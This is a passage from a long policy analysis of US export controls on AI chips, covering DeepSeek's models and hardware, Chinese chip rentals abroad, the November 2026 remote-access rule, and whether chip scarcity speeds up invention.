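The case that the controls failed is that they were meant to hold back Chinese AI, yet a Chinese company nearly caught up using chips designed to comply with them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further, suggesting that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because Chinese engineers were learning to use limited resources more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* claims only that controls can't completely stop a country from building near-frontier models.

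Amodei argued that V3 was roughly in line with the existing cost trend. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out about a year after companies had developed the American models it was compared with, and it was still somewhat worse, a gap Amodei put at a factor of two in compute. A model that cost an eighth as much would therefore be on trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. On this account, V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and was unusual mainly because a Chinese company was first to reach the expected cost.

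DeepSeek probably received its H800s before October 2023, while selling them to China was still legal, and the H20 was also legal at the time. If it had any H100s, it could have obtained them only through smuggling, but Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls. Amodei took this mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because a company with free access would have bought only H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

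Amodei runs a DeepSeek competitor and was campaigning for stricter controls, but the point about dates holds regardless. V3 was a test of the 2022 rule, which let Nvidia sell China a chip nearly as good as its best. It provides little evidence about the stricter 2023 rule, because DeepSeek was still using chips it had bought before then.

For the same reason, V3 is poor evidence that the controls were working. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and guessed that it had a third to a half as many chips as the major ones. If so, the controls had barely slowed it by the end of 2024. Amodei expected them to matter more in the next generation of data centres, when a leading company would need millions of chips, because smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but could hardly hide $100 billion worth.

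### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's difficulty replacing its ageing Nvidia chips suggests that the controls mattered. The obvious substitute was Ascend, the Chinese company Huawei's line of AI chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, had failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. It kept using Huawei's chips for inference.

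Inference is easier than training because a small group of chips can answer a user on its own. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and one faulty chip or program can hold up the rest. The problem extended beyond DeepSeek. As late as June 2026, Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

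That month, the Shenzhen government announced that a team led by Huawei had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for the post-training of DeepSeek's V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training turns a model that has learned from a mass of text into a useful assistant, and it usually takes much less computing than the earlier training. For V3, it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, although developers of reasoning models now use far more. The result shows that Ascend chips can adjust a very large model, which is much less demanding than training one from scratch.

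DeepSeek now plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main chip. Liang has told investors that training on Chinese chips is a major priority, and he expected Huawei's first deliveries as early as the last quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). If V5 arrives on schedule, DeepSeek will have switched to Chinese training chips about five years after the first controls.

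Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are fairly optimistic about DeepSeek's switch to Huawei chips. They call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. In September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several programs that its models depend on. But Shan and Patel also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and good software won't increase Huawei's chip production.

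### V4 and the chips behind it

V4 appeared in April 2026, two and a half years after the H800 ban, so it is a better test of the stricter controls than V3. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, so each of those took at most about ten times as many as V4-Pro.

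DeepSeek kept making its models more efficient. When working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the attention memory of V3.2, a later version of V3, and about a quarter of the arithmetic for each new token. On standard reasoning tests, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, from which DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. This is the company's own estimate from public tests, and V4-Pro also trailed the best closed models on tests of knowledge and of work as an agent.

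How strongly this suggests that the controls had failed depends on which chips DeepSeek used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examines the weights of models that Chinese companies have released. A model's weights start as random numbers, which depend partly on the type of chip that generates them. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their starting values. The investigators recovered these traces and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them.

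Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group contain traces that match Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper chips. The investigators confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and for V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4. The traces identify only the chips that created a model's starting weights. A company could create those weights on one type of chip and train on another, but it would have little reason to.

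If DeepSeek did train V4 on Blackwell chips, the controls failed to keep them from Chinese developers, whether smugglers brought them into China or the companies used them in data centres abroad. But V4 would not prove that a developer can keep up without the best American hardware. The investigation can't show how many Blackwell chips the companies had. Thousands would be enough for a training run of V4's size, which would be consistent with Amodei's view that the controls could only ever stop much larger numbers.

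### What happened to the lag

Chinese developers should have fallen further behind American ones if the chip controls had worked as intended, or gained on them if the controls had backfired, as Brookings suggested they might. Until the summer of 2026, the lag neither grew nor shrank for long. Amodei estimated it at seven to ten months for V3, DeepSeek estimated three to six months for V4, and CFR put it at six to eight months after Kimi K3 came out in July. The average since 2023 is seven months. The longer estimates from the autumn of 2026 may be an early sign that the controls are taking effect, but American companies also began to block distillation around then.

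If Chinese developers would otherwise have matched the American pace, and the controls had halved their compute from October 2023 on, they would have slowed to 71% of that pace under the square-root rule. By a rough calculation, their lag would have grown by nearly ten months by July 2026. It did not grow by anything like that much. Either the controls reduced their compute by much less than half, or they made up for the loss in other ways, such as distillation and smuggled chips. It is also possible that they would have closed the gap entirely without the controls.

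There is no good baseline for judging whether the controls slowed China down or sped it up. Epoch's seven-month average lag is measured from 2023, after the controls began, and no similar country developed AI without them. The most defensible conclusion is that the controls were weak at first, because Chinese firms had the H800 and existing stocks, and weak later because chips still got through. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips and its founder's complaints suggest that the controls did hold it back somewhat. The lag offers little support for Brookings' claim that they sped China up, although they may well have encouraged some of DeepSeek's inventions.

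### Why a brake on the leader is different

DeepSeek's case concerns c, the speed of a developer that is following a leader. Chinese developers stayed close to the American pace for four years despite the controls, so c is hard to reduce by restricting chips alone. A government that wants to lengthen its lead before slowing its own companies should not assume that chip controls will lengthen it within a year or two.

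The DeepSeek case is almost no evidence about r, the speed of a developer that nobody is ahead of. V3 came close to models that American companies had trained nearly a year earlier, and Amodei describes R1 as essentially a replication of o1. DeepSeek did this cheaply and with originality, but it knew from the start that such models were possible. If American companies had stopped before o1, DeepSeek would have had to discover for itself that long reasoning was worth the investment, and its low costs don't show how long that would have taken. DeepSeek's success also had no visible effect on how soon the frontier advanced, since American companies were ahead of it throughout.

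The two brakes can also restrict different things. Chip controls limit one resource and leave a company free to make up for it with better methods. A company ordered to stop training new models does not have that option. A cap on compute falls in between. Under Larsen and Dean's proposed cap, a company would move at about 48% of its normal speed, or about 68% if the shortage led it to a twofold saving that it would not otherwise have found. Regulators who want a particular delay might therefore have to lower the cap as methods improve.

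DeepSeek's H800s also point to a problem with designing a brake, which is that companies can act before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that new export rules take time to write and that Chinese companies can use the advance notice to stockpile chips and machines. American companies that knew a slowdown was coming could similarly bring their largest training runs forward. The frontier would then jump shortly before the brake took hold, cancelling part of the delay without any help from China.

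## Renting chips in other countries

A company can train a model without importing chips by renting them in another country and using them over the internet. Chinese developers could do this legally until November 2026, and this offshore compute probably helps explain why the chip controls did so little to lengthen their lag.

### How a rental works

A non-Chinese data-centre operator buys Nvidia chips and installs them in a country where the United States allows it. The operator then sells access to the chips as a cloud service. TechSpot notes that American rules did not forbid this. A Chinese company signs a contract, sometimes through a foreign subsidiary, and sends its code and training data to the data centre. Its engineers manage the training run from China and download the finished weights, while the chips stay abroad.

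When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, Nvidia profits from selling chips that it could not ship to China, and the company that operates them collects the rent. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), the subsidiary accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The deal also helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft, so a Chinese developer helped finance a supplier to one of the leading American developers.

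Renting gives Chinese companies better hardware than they can buy at home, but the foreign operator can end the rental, for instance if Washington changes its rules. Chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working after such a change.

### Why export law did not cover it

American export law applied when a chip or a piece of software crossed a border. In January 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026). Chinese companies could therefore still legally use restricted chips over a network when the chip controls began in 2022.

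The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision also caused confusion about whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, in Malaysia for example, could buy chips outright. At the end of May 2026 BIS said that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Nobody has established how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime. The BIS statement applied to buying chips, and renting them remained legal.

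Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to renting chips abroad that summer. The US government said Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, but the Senate had not acted on the bill.

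The matter then became urgent because of a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. In November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The government issued its rule on renting the following week.

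### How much China rents and smuggles

Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total rated speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute by two separate methods and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from each. The writer admits that the close match could be a coincidence.

Estimates of smuggling are fairly well grounded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up cases from indictments and investigative reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch estimates that the real figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's compute, or about a quarter if ChinaTalk's larger total for China is used.

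Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In one criminal case, US prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and that a substantial portion went to China. The defendants, who include a co-founder of Super Micro, have not been convicted.

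Much less is known about renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but its main point is that nobody knows the amount, because the cloud companies do not publish it. The upper bound is almost certainly far too high, since it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese compute. If the lower bound is about right, Chinese companies rent roughly as much compute as they smuggle.

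Moonshot reportedly prefers overseas providers, but it may also have used banned chips at home. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that Bloomberg obtained documents describing a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256 chips, far fewer than a company needs to train a model like Kimi K3 in a reasonable time.

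### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates rentals by restricting the supply of chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies to data centres in any country, and it covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad because it depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo face the same restriction.

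| Situation | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides significant compute to Chinese companies | Yes. BIS decides case by case |
| A data centre already provided such compute before the rule | Yes, within 90 days, if it wants to continue |
| Supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them | Yes, unless the recipient or its parent is based in the United States |
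| A data centre runs recommendation systems for a Chinese online shop or social network | Not under the rule on renting |

American companies can use the exemption in the five listed countries only if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The 90-day deadline for existing rentals falls on 17 February 2027. An operator that misses it risks losing access to future American chips, which would be a serious penalty because operators have to keep buying new ones.

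"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. On that many chips, DeepSeek V3's final training run would have taken five months, and V4-Pro's, which used three times as many operations, would have taken more than a year. A Chinese company could still serve users or run small experiments below the limit, but it could hardly keep up with the frontier. ByteDance's rental in Norway is roughly six times the threshold.

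BIS also counts linked data centres together, and the licence requirement applies if an operator takes on large Chinese customers after receiving its chips, as Morrison Foerster explains.

Several gaps remain. Suppliers and data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which may be difficult when the contract is with a subsidiary. The same chips can run recommendation systems or train AI, so someone has to check what a customer is using them for. BIS can approve any rental, and its willingness to refuse may depend on relations with Beijing. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

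The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows but does not abandon the old position that supplying computing capacity is not an export. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of some past rentals contestable. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change it.

### Early effects

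Chinese companies began to react before the rule existed. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story from 12 November, described companies asking overseas operators to reserve chips for them because they expected new restrictions. Traders in China were stockpiling banned chips for the same reason. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also begun to limit how much its partners could rent to Chinese customers, with a 51% quota for customers from elsewhere. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

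The clearest effect so far is that Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $4 an hour per chip, twice the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the money would have bought about 13 times as many chip-hours as V3's final training run used, on much faster chips. The rule evidently stopped a large compute purchase, although Moonshot may still find the capacity elsewhere.

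Moonshot reportedly expects that losing access to overseas chips would double its usual six-month interval between major models. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would slip from about January 2027 to mid-2027. If the longer interval means that Moonshot's research would run at half speed, the company would lose three quarters of its research compute under the square-root rule, or half if speed is proportional to compute. Either figure would mean that Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres. But a release schedule is a loose measure of progress, because the company could use the extra months to make a larger improvement.

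At half speed, Moonshot's lag would grow by six months a year. The effect on China as a whole would probably be smaller, since other developers may rely less on foreign chips. On the lowest estimate, China rents about a quarter of its compute abroad. If it lost that much, its developers would slow to 87% of their previous speed and their lag would grow by just over a month and a half a year. The best Chinese model might then come from a company with more chips at home.

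### Where the demand could go next

Moonshot was looking for compute in Europe before the rule. It was in talks with at least one data centre about renting 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot wanted them mainly to serve users but was also interested in chips for training. Even chips that only serve users can speed up research by freeing other chips for experiments. Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year that Chinese developers had also discussed renting Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

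A rental moved from Indonesia to Europe would still be subject to the licence requirement, which covers data centres everywhere. But it would avoid the extra checks on every chip shipment to the five listed countries, so European operators' own checks on their customers would matter more. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. American officials can therefore respond as demand moves from one country to another, if they are willing to use these measures against allies.

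Governments have less control over smuggling. A company that can't rent chips abroad will pay more for them at home, and some already seem to, judging by black-market prices. Smuggling may therefore replace some of the compute that the rule cuts off, although hiding large shipments is harder than signing a rental contract. If Anthropic is right that these loopholes, together with distillation, have kept Chinese developers close behind, much of the leakage from chip controls came through gaps that governments can narrow.

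Like other chip controls, the rule could delay the frontier only if American companies later stopped. If it reduced the follower's compute by a quarter, the 12-month halt in the earlier example would delay the frontier by about 10.3 months instead of 9.5.

The rule could matter more for what happens to American chips during such a halt. Cloud companies based in the United States own about 16 million H100-equivalents, and they would want new customers for any that American developers no longer needed. If Chinese companies rented 5% of the 16 million, China's compute would grow by 800,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter. An American halt could then speed up the Chinese developers trying to overtake American ones. The licence requirement lets the US government prevent this, at least for chips in other countries.

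## Whether restrictions cause inventions that speed up everyone

A brake on AI could in principle make advanced AI arrive sooner. The leakage rate would then be above 100%, because development elsewhere would more than make up for the delay. Critics of the chip controls come close to making this argument. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a think tank's commentary on two economic studies, warns that American pressure seems to be speeding up Chinese innovation while costing American firms the revenue they need to stay ahead.

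That would shorten China's lag, but it would not necessarily move the frontier. For the whole world to speed up, four things have to happen:

1. A shortage of chips makes it more valuable to save compute.
2. Engineers find savings that nobody would otherwise have found as soon.
3. They publish them.
4. Developers with more chips use the same savings in larger models.

Chinese companies do publish a great deal. Amodei agrees that companies put almost any gain in efficiency into smarter models rather than lower costs, and he expected American developers to use any DeepSeek discoveries that were new to them. But it is doubtful whether the shortage causes these gains.

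### Scarcity and invention in other industries

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. David Popp tested the idea on American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patenting in energy technologies.

Cutting off trade can have a similar effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, cite two examples. After China cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, industries around the world that depend on these metals innovated more. When the Napoleonic Wars cut France off from British trade, French firms adopted mechanized cotton spinning sooner. But British inventors had already developed those machines, so the blockade helped France catch up without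 advancing the technology.

The Porter hypothesis applies the idea to regulation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt inventions that repay some or all of the cost of complying. Abiri, who uses this research to defend AI regulation, also cites a 2017 review that found such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and led to some extra invention in cleaner technologies. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when American manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 1%, their research spending rose by 0.15%, but their patents did not clearly increase. There is better evidence that rules change what firms research than that they pay for themselves.

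At least one AI safety technique has also made models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI safer. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT later that year. No law required this research, but a rule that made companies work on controlling their models could lead to similar inventions, since a model that does what people ask is also easier to sell.

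### What controls did to Chinese firms

The best evidence on export controls and invention comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of products with military uses. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, so Liu and colleagues could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

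The restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the affected technologies.

This is good evidence that controls can make the targeted firms invent more, but weaker evidence that the world gained new technology, because a firm can file a patent for its own version of something Americans already sell. The firms in the study lost parts and machines, whereas an AI developer that loses chips also loses the means to run its experiments.

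Controls can also shrink the firms they target. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial data from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology, with other Chinese firms. Being put on the list cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not generally put it out of business. Other studies cited in the paper found that firms on the list did more research and filed more patents. A firm can therefore become more inventive and still be much less able to build anything large.

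### What controls did to American firms

If chip controls hurt American chipmakers enough, the next generation of chips could arrive later, which would slow the frontier. The two effects CEPA complains about would therefore move the frontier date in opposite directions.

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compares American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese firms with similar American companies. The suppliers' share prices fell by an abnormal 2.5%, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value, or $857 million for the average supplier. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years.

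In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked directly at research and found no sign of harm. Schumacher took the 30 companies in a leading chip-industry share index, used their calls with investors to identify those affected by the controls, and compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after.

| Controls | Measure | Affected firms | Unaffected firms |
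|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | Research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

The 2022 figures don't show that controls cause research. The affected firms sold AI chips and the machines to make them, and demand for both rose sharply after ChatGPT. Schumacher lists this demand as one possible explanation, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers, and market shares large enough to protect research budgets. Without the controls, these firms might have spent even more on research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) warns, based on an economic model, that losing the Chinese market altogether would reduce chipmakers' revenue and could lower their research spending. So far, the AI boom has made any such loss hard to see.

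While chips are scarce, the controls may speed up American developers, who can buy the chips that China cannot. Suppose China would otherwise have bought a tenth of the supply and American developers the rest. With the controls, the Americans would have 11% more chips and, under the square-root rule, work about 5% faster. That would advance the frontier by nearly three extra weeks each year, even without new inventions.

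### Chinese methods in American models

American companies have adopted some Chinese methods, but the most successful one predates the chip shortage. Rotary position embedding, a way of representing each word's position in a text, came from a Chinese company in 2021, the year before the chip controls began. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 24 methods behind the initial training of Meta's Llama 3, and rotary position embedding is the only Chinese one.

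DeepSeek's inventions came after the controls. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its models, cites DeepSeek's method of spreading work evenly among experts. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 uses a version of DeepSeek's GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning without the second network that earlier methods trained to judge the model's progress. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, told Congress that DeepSeek had also prompted American companies to explore more efficient methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their models for outsiders to tell what they have borrowed.

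The savings from DeepSeek's method are probably smaller than they sound for a company that already has good methods. DeepSeek reported that its compressed attention memory took up 93.3% less space than in its previous model, as the video *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer* mentions. But Google researchers had published another way to shrink this memory a year earlier, and Llama 3 used it. Judging by the two models' published dimensions, DeepSeek's method stores a little over a quarter as much per layer as Llama 3's. It also saves far more in running a model than in training one.

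American companies would probably have found similar savings soon anyway. In 2017, Google researchers had already built language models with mixture-of-experts layers, the source of V3's largest saving. Barnett also lists American work from October 2023 on training with 8-bit numbers, and Meta's method for predicting several words at once, which came out eight months before DeepSeek's version. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer who disputes Amodei's case for export controls still calls DeepSeek's success "the inevitable next step" and attributes it to excellent engineering with existing tools.

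Efficiency was also improving quickly across the field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four or five each year, although the margin of error runs from no improvement to a tenfold reduction. At fourfold a year, the compute needed halves every six months, so a Chinese method that halves it puts its users at most six months ahead of the trend, and only until someone else would have found the method.

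### Whether scarcity or compute produces more ideas

Some evidence suggests that the compute shortage changed what Chinese researchers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards compressing models and running them efficiently. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more copies of public language-model code to build on, with an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for Americans. These are correlations from years when interest in such models was rising everywhere. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits limited compute with encouraging DeepSeek's new attention method and GRPO. Amodei, however, says the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated.

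Epoch AI sees one advantage in having few chips. A developer with small training runs can try risky ideas, because a failure wastes less compute than in a huge run. But Epoch thinks plentiful compute for experiments helps more. It points out that modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with compute, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Rich companies can also copy the inventions of poor ones, especially when these are public.

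Barnett's figures partly support the argument that scarcity leads to invention. Barnett estimated the compute used in the published experiments behind 36 methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in China.

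However, DeepSeek's own inventions needed far more compute than most, and they account for three of the five most compute-intensive methods on the list. The experiments for its attention method took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as those for the original transformer, but only about a twentieth of V3's training run. DeepSeek could run these experiments because it still had plenty of chips. The compute needed to develop new methods is also growing by about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which burden a developer short of chips the most.

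*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the biggest advances depend on scale. The researchers removed or replaced individual improvements in small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer saved much more, and the saving grew with the size of the training run. They estimate that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so the figure for large models is an extrapolation.

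A developer short of chips is therefore less likely to discover an improvement whose value appears only at scale. If it did find one, American companies would gain more from it than the inventor would. A large worldwide speed-up from Chinese invention is therefore unlikely but possible.

### Encryption and satellites

American controls on encryption in the 1990s show how restrictions can create foreign competitors. For several years, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one of these keys in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 computers. The following year, the US National Academies warned in a report that the controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition", as quoted by Liu and colleagues.

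Foreign competition did grow. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, 22% more than 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. Two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Its successor, OpenSSL, later ran on a large share of the world's web servers, including American ones. The United States lifted most of the limits in January 2000.

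OpenSSL's history fits the four steps well, except that the Australians reproduced an American protocol rather than inventing a better one. Demand for encryption was also growing with the internet, so the controls probably caused only part of the 22%.

The satellite controls had a clearer effect on who led the market than on the technology. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites and their parts as weapons under its export rules. The Economist reported in 2008 that American manufacturers had held an average of 83% of the commercial satellite market before the change and 50% since. The European company Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without restricted American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets. European engineers had spent their time making substitutes for parts that already existed, which helped European sales but did little to improve satellites.

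### China's own chip industry

The controls may speed up China's chip production more than its discovery of algorithms. Crosignani and colleagues found that restricted Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, which gives those suppliers the customers and experience they need to improve. Annual revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking machines, rose from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024.

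China would have built up its chip industry without the controls, though perhaps more slowly. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion chip fund. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the fund as the third round of state investment in a decade, so the policy began well before 2022. Beijing also helps Chinese chipmakers by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips, although Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

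If a stronger chip industry later raised a Chinese developer's speed at the frontier from 50% to 80% of the American pace, a three-year American halt that began with China seven months behind would delay the global frontier by about 13 months instead of 21.5. The United States would also lose much of its power to slow China by withholding chips. Controls therefore lengthen the American lead now but could leave the United States less able to slow AI in the 2030s, so they are most useful to a government that plans to use the lead soon.

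### The likely size of the effect

As a rough calculation, suppose Chinese developers supply a tenth of the algorithmic savings that American developers use, which is more than twice their share of Barnett's list for Llama 3. If the shortage made them 41% more inventive, like the firms in Liu's study, algorithms at the frontier would improve about 4% faster, a gain of two weeks a year. If the shortage instead halved their compute and they found no extra savings in response, they would find savings at 71% of their former rate, and the frontier would lose about ten days a year. If they supplied a third of the savings, the effect would range from a loss of five weeks a year to a gain of seven.

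Chip controls barely delay the frontier directly, so even a small gain from the inventions they cause could outweigh that delay. American developers can also buy chips that would have gone to China, so the most likely net effect is that the frontier arrives a few weeks earlier for each year of controls. The direction is uncertain because nobody has measured how much American companies borrow from Chinese developers or how much research chipmakers have given up. The size is less uncertain, because a much larger speed-up would need a breakthrough that only a shortage could have produced, and none of DeepSeek's known methods looks like one.

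An American halt could delay the frontier by many months, so inventions that sped it up by weeks would hardly change the result. A cap on American developers' compute carries more risk, because any compute-saving methods it prompted would remain after the cap ended. At the usual rate of progress, a method that halved compute needs, and that developers would otherwise have missed, could cancel up to six months of the delay once they could use all their chips again.

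## Whether open-weight models could replace a slowed frontier

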